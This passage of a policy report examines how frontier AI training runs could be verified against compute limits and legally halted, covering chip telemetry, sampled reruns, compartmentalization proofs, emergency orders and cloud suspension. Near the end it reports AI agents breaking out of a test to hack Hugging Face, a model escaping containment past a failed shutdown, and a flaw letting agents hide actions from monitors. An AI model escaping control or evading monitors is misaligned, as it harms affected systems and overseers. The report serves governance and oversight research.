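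The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* describes a small demonstration that used Trusted Platform Modules, security chips already common in computers, to link the inputs of a fine-tuning job to the resulting model. The demonstration used fine-tuning in place of a full training run, so it didn't test whether the method works across thousands of machines.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a more ambitious design, flexHEG, in which a separate secure processor checks the AI chip's work. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and add it to existing chips. No government appears to have used one.

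Signed records could be more precise than any outside sensor, but relying on them means trusting the company that made the chip. A Chinese laboratory might suspect an American manufacturer of helping its government forge or read the records. Inspectors also need a way to recognise disguised training code, a problem that Baker and colleagues list as unsolved.

### Re-running a sample of the declared work

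An operator could also give inspectors a full log of its jobs and let them rerun a few chosen at random. If a third of the logged work is false, a sample of ten equal-sized jobs will include at least one false entry about 98 percent of the time (1 − (2/3)^10). If only 1 percent is false, inspectors need to sample about 300 jobs for a 95 percent chance of including a false entry.

The log must also account for enough of the cluster's time to rule out a hidden training run. A laboratory with 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. At full speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 28 million of them, so inspectors can leave no more than 13 percent of the time unverified. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, the limit is 1.3 percent.

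Repeating a job doesn't always give the same result, because chips can round numbers differently or add them in a different order. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes a way to control those differences, so that an auditor can repeat the training and compare fingerprints of the weights saved along the way with those from the original run. If the final fingerprints differ, the auditor checks the midpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. Twenty comparisons are enough to find the first disputed step among a million.

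Repeating the work requires access to the developer's secret weights and data. As a safeguard, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records a fingerprint of all traffic entering and leaving the data center. Inspectors would receive only the fingerprints. The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* adds random challenges, in which the operator must enter the original data into an isolated computer that reports only an agreed result. The device would make it harder to take the finished model out of the building unnoticed, but it wouldn't directly prevent hidden training.

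Zero-knowledge proofs might remove the need to share secrets. They prove mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a developer could prove the size of a training run without disclosing the data. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) dispute earlier judgements that the method is impractical for the largest models.

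*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that proofs of inference have been tested on models with up to 70 billion weights. It also notes that proving a replay is correct doesn't prove that the original computation took place. A dishonest operator could therefore log inference that never happened and later reproduce it perfectly. Inspectors can guard against this by comparing the log with traffic fingerprints and power readings taken at the time.

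### Proofs of compartmentalization

A 2026 paper, *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, proposes testing whether a data center's work is compartmentalized, a property that inference naturally has and frontier training necessarily lacks. Roughly, work is compartmentalized if inspectors can divide it into small, separate pieces that each start from the same fixed model, take in a little data, do a limited amount of computation and produce a small output.

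A chatbot fits this description. Its answer depends on the model and the conversation so far, and a million-token conversation takes up only about 4 megabytes. Inspectors can reproduce the answer without knowing what the chips did for other customers.

Training is different because each step depends on the results of all the earlier ones. To reproduce the 50,000th step, inspectors need either the weights after the 49,999th or enough data and computing time to repeat the run from the beginning. For a model with a trillion weights, the weights and the other numbers that training carries forward commonly occupy more than 10 terabytes, over two million times as much space as the long conversation. Dividing the run into smaller steps doesn't help, because each step still needs those numbers.

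The test therefore checks how results depend on one another, without requiring inspectors to recognise a particular training method. The paper claims that a data center couldn't pass while carrying out a frontier run, even with an algorithm designed to deceive the test, and that developers wouldn't have to reveal confidential information or stop serving customers. These arguments are theoretical and still need to be tried in a working data center, against an opponent trying to cheat the test.

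Two practical problems would remain. Developers regularly replace the models they serve, so inspectors would have to check where each new set of weights came from. Generating attempts for reinforcement learning looks like inference, so a data center could pass the test while sending those attempts to a training run elsewhere.

| Method | What the operator must allow | What it could expose | Evidence by December 2026 |
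|---|---|---|---|
| Chip telemetry | Access to protected readings | Patterns of use | Tests on up to eight chips |
| Outside power sensors | Installation and guarding of sensors | Patterns of use, and perhaps details of the model's design | Tests on single chips; simulations of whole sites |
| Link limits | Rewiring and regular inspection | Almost nothing about the model | Designs |
| Signed chip records | New or modified hardware | Depends on what the chip records | Small demonstration with fine-tuning |
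| Re-running sampled work | Full logs and a trusted place to repeat jobs | Weights, data and code, unless protected | Research prototypes |
| Compartmentalization proofs | A way to check that outputs follow from small inputs | Little, according to the paper | Theoretical argument |

### Limits on research

A government might also restrict research into better training methods, since such methods weaken any compute threshold. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how inspectors could check compliance but takes no position on which research to forbid.

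Workload monitoring would be much less useful for detecting research into new AI methods. Scher cites Barnett's analysis of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s, or around 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100s can perform that many operations in under four days, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. Larger experiments are easier to detect, and researchers often need them because ideas that work in a small model may fail in a big one.

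The paper lists 28 possible measures, most of which concern people and organisations more than chips. They include whistleblower programmes, auditors inside laboratories, registration of research plans, and software that checks code for forbidden methods. For declared chips, inspectors could review training code for new techniques or allow the chips to run only approved models.

Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so monitoring them is conceivable, but it would be far more intrusive than metering a data center. Scher acknowledges that some of the measures may prove undesirable. A US rule requiring official review before publication would face a serious free-speech challenge. The number of people to monitor will also matter less as AI systems take over more of the research.

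### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a regulator monitors 1,000 clusters, two of which are breaking the law, with a test that catches 95 percent of violators and wrongly flags 5 percent of lawful clusters. On average, the test will flag about 50 lawful clusters and about two violators. If a second check on the flagged clusters also catches 95 percent of violators but wrongly confirms only 0.2 percent of lawful clusters, it will confirm an average of 1.8 violators and 0.1 lawful clusters.

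| | Number of clusters | Expected alarms after the first test | Expected alarms after the second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violators | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Lawful operators | 998 | 49.9 | 0.1 |

After the first test, only about one alarm in 27 is genuine, so a regulator who shut down every flagged cluster would stop about 50 lawful businesses to catch two violators. After the second check, about 95 percent of the remaining alarms are genuine. With a weaker check that wrongly confirmed 3.6 percent of lawful clusters, only half would be.

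The second check has to use different evidence from the first. If an unusual but lawful program draws power in a pattern that resembles training, measuring its power again will probably give the same wrong result. Inspectors should rerun a sample of the logged jobs, examine saved weights and interview staff. They would have to finish within days to leave time to stop a 90-day run.

The numbers are worse for continuous monitoring of individual chips. Kimpson's test produced one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours. At that rate, 32,000 chips would produce about 3,600 alarms an hour. A regulator could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when thousands of chips raised one together, as they would in a large training run. A cluster-wide software update might also set off all the alarms, so operators should declare such changes beforehand.

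Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which prompts questions but doesn't establish a violation. Both sides should agree in advance on what happens after an alarm. Otherwise a violator can blame every alarm on faulty equipment, and an overcautious regulator can treat every fault as cheating. The first test can also miss violators. With a 95 percent detection rate, there is about a 10 percent chance that it misses at least one of the two.

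### What a court would want to see

An alarm is enough for a regulator to open an investigation, but a court would want evidence about a particular training run. No country appears to have tried such a case, so a court's requirements have to be inferred from ordinary rules of evidence and the likely wording of a compute limit.

The regulator would first have to prove how much computation the job used, at a minimum. A prosecutor needs the lowest plausible figure, whereas a cautious cloud provider assumes that the chips ran at full speed. If records show that one job used 40 million H100-hours, and experts agree that the chips reached at least 30 percent of peak speed, the job took at least 4.3×10^25 FLOP. That would prove a breach of a 10^25 FLOP limit, even if nobody could establish the exact total. The usual estimate from weights and data would provide a separate check.

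The regulator also has to show that the computation belonged to one run. A laboratory might claim that the 40 million hours covered a dozen unrelated experiments, each below the limit. Saved copies of the weights are probably the best evidence against this. If experts can start from one copy, apply the logged data and arrive at the next, they can show that the copies are successive stages of the same model. This also helps where a developer has split a job between providers. Fingerprints of the files, recorded at the time, would make it much harder to claim that someone altered them later. The regulator would also need a record of everyone who had handled the files.

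Proving that the developer knew about the limit would depend mostly on documents and witnesses. A licence application that names the limit would be strong evidence, especially alongside a planning document that forecasts a run above it or a message warning that the run has passed it. Legislators could allow civil fines without proof of knowledge and require it only for criminal charges, which prosecutors in American and English courts must prove beyond reasonable doubt.

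Evidence from new detection methods might not reach the jury. American federal judges decide whether scientific evidence is reliable enough to admit, and they can consider whether anyone has tested the method, how often it is wrong and whether other experts accept it. A defence lawyer would point out that Kimpson tested a single chip, as did Gargiulo and Kulp. For now, power readings are more useful for deciding where to look than for proving a case, and a prosecutor would do better to rely on job logs, saved weights and testimony from people who worked on the run.

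## Ordering a run to stop: injunctions, emergency orders and export controls

A strong case against a developer does little good if the training run finishes before anyone can order it to stop. As of early December 2026, no American or EU official appears to have a clear power to halt a domestic training run merely because it is too large. The US Commerce Department can act within hours, but only if it can identify an export. A federal judge, who can act within days, can only enforce an existing legal duty. Bills in Congress would let officials suspend work on a dangerous model, but neither chamber appears to have passed one.

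To compare these routes, suppose the enforcer discovers the example run on day 30 and already has solid evidence. By then the run has used about 3.3×10^25 FLOP, and each further day adds about 1.1×10^24 FLOP.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The fastest tool is the "is informed" letter, a non-public notice in which BIS tells one company that a named activity now needs an export licence. The company must comply once it receives the letter, and BIS does not have to hold a hearing or publish a rule first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department can send one when it finds that an activity may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department has sent these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

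On 12 June 2026, the government apparently used the same power against a frontier AI developer. Anthropic announced that it had received an "export controls directive" to suspend access to two of its advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that day, presumably because it couldn't quickly check each user's nationality. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*.

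The legal basis is uncertain because the government hasn't published the directive. Anthropic said the directive cited "national security authorities". Media reports said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued it, so Just Security concludes that the basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's main authority over exports with both civilian and military uses.

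The government hasn't made its case in public either. Anthropic said officials were worried about reported "jailbreaks", which are ways to get around the models' safeguards against misuse. If a jailbreak exposed dangerous abilities, people could have kept using it for the months it takes to write a public rule, and publishing the reasons might have helped others copy it. Officials could also point out that they lifted the controls after 18 days. Just Security adds that Commerce may have no alternative to private, one-off directives unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules.

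Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models. If so, it is unclear why the government singled out Anthropic. The Department of War had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February, and some observers suspected that the administration was targeting it. Outsiders can't test that suspicion while the government keeps its reasons secret. The order was unprecedented in its breadth, and the administration that issued it had promised a "hands off" approach to exports of AI models.

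The government lifted the directive, apparently before any court had ruled on it. The episode shows that a single letter can take a frontier model offline within a day. It is weaker evidence that a letter could stop a training run, because the directive, as Anthropic described it, restricted access to two finished models.

### Whether an export order could stop training at home

If US citizens train a model in Texas on chips bought in the United States, and no foreign national can see the weights or the code, there is no export for BIS to license.

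Few frontier laboratories are likely to fit that description, because they employ engineers from many countries. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export", though permanent residents, among others, are exempt. BIS could therefore try to make a laboratory lock some of its engineers out of the run. That would slow the work, and a laboratory that couldn't quickly separate its staff might pause altogether, as Anthropic did with its users. But a laboratory with enough American engineers could lawfully continue.

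The 2018 act also lets Commerce control what Americans do, wherever they are, in connection with specific nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles or foreign military intelligence services. To use this power against a training run on day 30, officials would have to connect an unfinished, general-purpose model to a specific weapon. They might argue that a sufficiently capable model would help someone build one. The Supreme Court made such arguments harder in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which requires an agency to show clear authorization from Congress before it claims a power of great economic and political importance.

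A legally doubtful letter could still delay a run. The act exempts export control decisions from the usual procedure for challenging an agency in court, so a company is mainly limited to bringing constitutional claims or arguing that Commerce has gone beyond the act altogether. A company that ignores the letter while it litigates risks prosecution. Many companies would probably rather pause for a few weeks, as Anthropic did.

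BIS has much stronger legal authority to act against a foreign customer that rents American chips overseas. It could probably use a letter to restrict a named customer even below the November rule's threshold of about 750 H100s.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, whether or not exports are involved. The term "development" would naturally include training.

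A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. "Imminent" means present or impending.

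The Secretary would start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this if the danger was too close. The deadlines would fall as follows if the Secretary served an order on day 31 of the example run:

| Step | Limit in the bill | Latest day of the example run |
|---|---|---|
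| Provisional order takes effect | On service | 31 |
| Developer applies for a hearing | 10 days after service | 41 |
| Secretary holds the hearing and decides | 30 days after receiving the application | 71 |
| Provisional order lapses | 45 days after service | 76 |
| Final order lapses unless renewed | 90 days after issue | 166 |

The provisional order would also lapse seven days after the hearing decision, if that date came sooner. A developer who applied on day 31 could have a decision by day 61, and the Secretary would then have until day 68 to issue a final order. The Secretary couldn't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. A final order and each 90-day renewal would need a full written finding.

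These orders would pause the run without ending it. On day 30, the example run still needs 60 days of computing, so a developer that had kept its saved weights could resume training when the last order expired.

To make an order harder to evade, the bill would bind the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knew of the order and took part in the suspended work. That could include a cloud provider that kept the chips running. The order would normally cover any model made by altering the named model's weights, and any later model trained largely on the named model's outputs.

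A developer would have few ways to get a provisional order lifted quickly. It could ask the Secretary to rescind the order and get an answer within 14 days, but no court could block the order except on a constitutional claim. After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington. The court would have to set a schedule within 10 days, but the order would stay in force unless the court decided otherwise. The court could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

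An unfinished run may not fit the bill's definitions. A frontier model is one that "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations, and on day 30 the example run has used only a third of that. A developer could also argue that the run would never exceed the threshold, since it ends at exactly 10^26. However, the bill's definition of a frontier developer supports covering unfinished runs, because it includes a company that has "initiated the training" of such a model. A court would probably prefer this broader reading, since otherwise the power over development would begin only after most of the development was over. Congress could cover unfinished runs explicitly by adding "or is being trained".

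The model must also be "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", and a company still training its model could say that nobody had used it yet.

### What a judge would require

Under current law, an enforcer who wanted to stop a wholly domestic run would have to ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. The quickest kind is a temporary restraining order, which a judge can issue within a day or two, or even hours. To get one without notifying the developer, the applicant must present sworn facts clearly showing that immediate and irreparable harm would occur before the developer could respond. The applicant's lawyer must also describe in writing any efforts to give notice and explain why the court shouldn't require it. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it for another 14 if there is good reason.

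A preliminary injunction can last until the end of the case, but the developer must first have notice and a chance to oppose it. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the applicant must show that it is likely to win the case and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that an injunction serves the public interest.

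An injunction is a remedy for breaking the law, so a court needs an existing legal duty to enforce. A judge can't invent a compute limit just because a run looks dangerous, and no federal statute now sets one. California's attorney general can sue over violations of SB 53, but a developer could carry out the example run while meeting all of that law's publishing and reporting duties.

The Justice Department could sue if Congress passed a limit on training and authorized the department to enforce it. A private person would also need standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Someone who fears what a future model might do would probably fail that test. A company with a contract or copyright at stake is more likely to have standing, but the court still might not stop the run.

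Music publishers asked a federal court in California to stop Anthropic from using their song lyrics to train future models, and renewed their request in August 2024. The judge refused in March 2025, partly because they hadn't shown irreparable harm. That was about seven months after the renewed request, long enough for the example run to finish twice.

The government can move faster when it has a clear statute. In March 1979 it asked a court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on hydrogen bomb design. The judge issued a temporary restraining order on 9 March and a preliminary injunction on 26 March. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricted information about nuclear weapons and expressly let the attorney general seek injunctions. It dropped the case in September after another publication printed similar information.

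Irreparable harm would be the hardest part of a case about training. Officials could argue that someone can copy a finished model in minutes and that no court can then undo the copying. The developer would reply that nothing harmful happens during training, and that idle chips cost it about $1.5 million a day. The developer might never recover that money from the government, which doesn't have to post a bond to cover the losses from a wrongful injunction.

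Congress can change this test if it does so clearly. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must apply the usual requirements to injunctions sought by the federal labour board, because Congress hadn't clearly said otherwise. The FRONTIER Act clearly changes the test. If a company violated an emergency order or was about to, the court would have to order it to comply, and the government wouldn't need to prove irreparable harm.

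### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its draft bill, which Politico had obtained. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal district judge in Washington to suspend a model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* notes that the department couldn't act alone even if it decided a risk was imminent. The bill would bar any other federal agency or officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use.

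The draft uses the same figures as the FRONTIER Act, $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured, but it covers fewer causes. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. CNA reports that independent evaluators would have to tell Commerce about such a risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment.

It isn't clear that a judge could stop training under this draft. Published accounts say a judge could block a model's release or use, while the ban on action by other agencies also covers development. If the judge can block only release and use, the draft would give the enforcer no way to halt the example run and would bar other agencies from trying.

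Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that laboratories could pay their own evaluators, although the draft bars them from tying payment to the result. After the draft leaked, Anthropic defended its proposals as "sensible policies" that it had been promoting to lawmakers since June.

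A judge would be a useful check against orders like the one Anthropic received that month, but would add some delay. Published accounts mention no deadline for the judge's decision. If the draft allowed something like a temporary restraining order, the delay might be only a day or two.

### Where the bills stand

The FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees on 23 July, the latest action listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and no vote appears to have followed. Rep. Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, released a summary of a revised version on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Lau and colleagues report that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hadn't agreed to the changes. The revisions they describe concern state laws, incident reports and AI systems that help build other AI systems, not emergency orders.

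The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". It therefore probably would not cover a model that has never left the laboratory. The bill was still in committee in late November.

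Senators were also working on a bill in September. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) described a duty to design safe products and a role for federal courts. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In the version described in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026), the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A judge could enforce such a duty, but officials would still have to show that continuing a particular run was unreasonable.

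The senators don't appear to have introduced that bill. By November Ted Cruz, one of its drafters, was hoping for agreement on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Any bill that hasn't become law by 3 January will have to be reintroduced.

Democrats will then control both chambers, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government. President Trump has dismissed calls to regulate AI, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. With 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted.

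### The EU's power over models on the market

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission "request" that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can also request measures to reduce a systemic risk if its evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and can make any promises the provider makes in it binding. A provider that refuses a request can be fined.

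Taking a model off the market doesn't stop anyone from training it. The Commission might instead use its power to require risk reduction, because the Act requires providers to address systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. A developer that hadn't yet offered the model in Europe would cite the Act's exemption for research and development. The Commission doesn't appear to have tested either argument, or used Article 93 at all, by early December.

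Article 93 sets no deadlines, and the Commission would usually need to gather information and evaluate the model before acting. The Commission would have more influence over a company that already sells other models in Europe and wants to keep its goodwill.

### How quickly each route could work

The estimates below assume that officials have their evidence on day 30. If they have only an alarm from a monitoring system, confirming it would push every date back.

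| Route | Likely start of a halt | Could it stop a domestic run in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| "Is informed" letter | Day 30 or 31 | Only indirectly, by restricting exports or foreign access |
| FRONTIER Act provisional order | Day 31, or later if the developer gets notice | No, the bill isn't law |
| Temporary restraining order | Days 31 to 33 | Only if the run breaks an existing duty |
| Preliminary injunction | Around day 50 in a very fast case, often after day 90 | Only if the run breaks an existing duty |
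| Suspension under Anthropic's draft | Possibly within days, if the judge can act before a full hearing | No, it is only a draft |
| EU Article 93 | Probably after day 90 | Probably not |

The two kinds of court order work best together. A restraining order issued on day 32 and extended once would last until about day 60, leaving four weeks to argue over a preliminary injunction, more than the judge needed in *The Progressive*'s case. Without the restraining order, the developer could keep training during the argument.

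### Free speech, due process and political misuse

A developer might claim that an order to stop training is a prior restraint, meaning a government block on speech before anyone can hear it. Courts rarely allow prior restraints. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another federal appeals court upheld a ban on posting a DVD-copying program because the ban was aimed at what the program did, not at any message in it.

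Training seems further from speech than publishing code does, since it consists of calculations that nobody reads. A limit on total FLOP also applies regardless of what the model might later output. An emergency order would be easier to challenge if it were based on the danger that a model would explain how to make a weapon, because the order would then depend on the content of the model's answers. No court appears to have decided whether training a model counts as speech.

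Due process normally requires a hearing before the government takes away something valuable, but courts make exceptions for emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let officials halt a strip mine at once if it posed an imminent danger, with a hearing afterwards. That law gave officials five days to answer a request for temporary relief, while a developer under the FRONTIER Act could wait 30 days for a hearing decision. A developer whose 32,000 chips stood idle for the full 45 days of a provisional order could lose about $69 million, roughly half the cost of the run. A court might well ask why the hearing couldn't happen sooner.

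The June order makes political misuse a practical concern. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Secretary whom the president can dismiss would both issue orders and decide developers' first appeals. The bill does require written reasons, a copy to Congress within three days, and publication of final orders, but not provisional ones. It would also bar the president and every agency from restricting a frontier model by other means on the grounds of an imminent catastrophic risk.

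That last rule might not cover an export directive about a lesser danger, so officials could face fewer safeguards when they claimed less was at stake. Congress could close this gap by applying the same procedure to any order that suspends a frontier model on safety grounds. It could also let the Secretary stop a run for a week and require a judge's approval for anything longer, which would keep most of the speed without leaving the decision to one official.

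### Stopping a run that doesn't look dangerous

Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft allow an emergency order only when a catastrophe is imminent, and an unlicensed run may show no sign of one. Inspectors could test the partly trained model on day 30 and find nothing alarming, because dangerous abilities may emerge only later in training. The Secretary would then have no basis for an order, even if the developer had clearly broken a compute limit.

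Other licensing systems let officials stop unlicensed work without proving imminent danger. A city, for example, can order a builder to stop work simply for lacking a permit. A compute law could similarly let officials halt any run that lacks a required licence until the developer obtains one. Officials would need to prove only the size of the run and the missing licence, and they could reserve emergency orders for licensed runs that turn out to be dangerous.

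Whether such an order came in time would depend on how the law defined the offence. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the example run would have broken the law on day 9, three weeks before its discovery. If the law banned only runs that had already used 10^26 FLOP, the developer would still be within the limit on day 89. Legislators would therefore have to make it illegal to start an unlicensed run planned to reach 10^26 FLOP. An enforcer could then prove the violation on day 30 with a training plan or a 90-day reservation for 32,000 chips.

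## Making the stop hold: power, cloud access, seizure and chip locks

A developer ordered to stop can halt a training run within minutes, but it can restart later from almost the same point. To make the halt last, an enforcer has to control the saved copies of the unfinished model as well as the chips. As of early December 2026, no American or EU law appears to provide for this specifically. American officials would have to rely on cloud contracts, utility rules, seizure warrants and consumer protection law. Chip locks, which would slow or stop a chip unless someone renewed its licence, are still mostly designs.

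### Why a run can resume

Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a set of files containing the weights, the other numbers that training carries forward and the run's place in the data. Developers need checkpoints because hardware fails often and a serious failure could otherwise send the run back to the beginning.

If the developer saves a checkpoint every hour, it loses at most an hour of work when ordered to stop on day 30. The last checkpoint preserves the first third of the example run, and the rest would take 60 days on the same 32,000 H100s, 240 days on 8,000, or 19 days on 100,000.

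The files are also easy to move. A checkpoint for a trillion-weight model takes up more than 10 terabytes, and 17 trillion fragments of text, at four bytes each, would add about 70 terabytes. Four large hard drives could hold everything, and a 100-gigabit connection could send it abroad in about two hours.

An order to stop should therefore cover the checkpoints and data too. It could require the developer to list every copy, give one to a court under seal and leave the others where they are. A dishonest developer could still hide a copy, but using it would clearly violate the order.

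### How OpenAI paused its training

Halting training is technically easy for a willing developer, as OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows. In July, its AI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company paused research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each workload before letting it resume. It stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer.

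That run restarted on 28 August under stricter security rules, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company had called the run "planned" in August but said in September that it had "restarted" it, so it is unclear how far the run had got before the pause. OpenAI didn't give the run's size. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company trained its Astra model on more than 100,000 GPUs, a larger scale than the example run.

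OpenAI said it paused AI training for two weeks, and most of the effort went into making it safe to restart. The company said its new safeguards had required substantial engineering work and "incurred great cost" (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

A second pause showed that even a willing developer's off switch can fail. On 20 September a research model reached the internet from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. That delay hardly matters for a compute limit, since the example run would complete only about 0.1 percent of its computation in that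 time, but it matters much more if a model is attacking other systems.

OpenAI decided to start a fresh run instead of resuming that one. It restarted training of its most capable models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. These accounts of the pauses rely mainly on OpenAI's own statements, though two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined its internal systems earlier in the year and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this.

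### Suspension by the cloud provider

If a developer that rents its chips refuses to stop, the fastest remedy is for the cloud provider to suspend its account. Cloud contracts generally allow this when a customer breaks the law. A court order against the developer also binds anyone who knows about it and actively helps the developer disobey, which could include a provider that refuses to suspend the account. Courts can also sometimes order an uninvolved company to help. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order that made a telephone company help investigators record the numbers a suspect dialled. Either order would still need to rest on an existing legal duty.

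Amazon's cloud business suspended the social network Parler in January 2021, about a day after giving notice, saying Parler had failed to remove violent posts. A judge refused to make Amazon restore the service. Parler stayed offline for about five weeks, then returned with another host.

A developer could resume training elsewhere in the same way, so the provider should block downloads from the customer's storage before it stops the chips. Both steps could take minutes. Suspending an account used only for training wouldn't interrupt service for anyone else, but if the customer also ran a chatbot from the account, the chatbot's users would lose access. Suspension won't keep the customer from resuming if it has already copied its checkpoint to another provider, particularly a foreign one that a US court can't easily reach.

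### Disconnecting the power

A firm with its own cluster may still depend on a utility for power. American utilities can usually disconnect customers who don't pay or whose equipment is unsafe. Texas's SB 6 requires many new customers that use at least 75 megawatts to accept disconnection in a grid emergency. No general US law appears to let officials cut power to a data center because of what it computes.

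China has done something similar with bitcoin mining. In June 2021 officials in Sichuan province gave power companies two days to cut off 26 suspected mining projects, as part of a national crackdown. Many miners shipped their machines abroad, and others apparently continued in secret. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that China's share of global mining fell to almost nothing in July but was back to about a fifth by September. The estimate relied on internet addresses, which miners can disguise, so the real fall may have been smaller.

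A utility can disconnect a site within minutes of receiving an order, but a large data center usually has diesel generators and enough fuel for a day or two. Running 45 megawatts on diesel would take nearly 300,000 litres a day, or about ten tanker loads, so officials could stop the deliveries. A site with its own gas turbines would need a separate order to its gas supplier.

Disconnection can also do a lot of harm to others. If the unauthorized run shares a building with a hospital's records or a bank's payments, those services may fail too. Inspectors already inside could avoid this by switching off only the circuits that feed the cluster, though neither method erases the checkpoint.

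### Seizing the chips

With a warrant, federal agents can seize evidence of a crime or property used to commit one. The government can then seek ownership through a court process called forfeiture. These powers cover smuggled chips, but not chips that a laboratory bought legally and used to exceed a compute limit.

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash from a smuggling network. At $30,000 a chip, that sum would buy about 1,700 chips, a twentieth of what the example run needs.

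Removing a whole cluster would be slow. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so the example run's 4,000 servers weigh more than 500 tonnes. Agents would do better to shut the machines down, seal the rooms and post guards, which could take only a few hours. Forfeiture can follow months or years later.

Seizure can hurt people who have done nothing wrong. When US authorities shut down the file-sharing site Megaupload in 2012, its users lost access to lawful files as well as pirated ones. The company that had rented the site more than 1,100 servers said it was paying about $9,000 a day to preserve them. Seizing chips rented by an unlicensed developer could likewise hurt the cloud provider that owns them, which may not have known about the violation. Seizure also fails if the developer can get enough chips elsewhere to continue training from its checkpoint.

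### Deleting the weights

Deleting the model would remove what the developer gained from the run. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has already required several companies to delete models, using its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices and sometimes a law protecting children's data.

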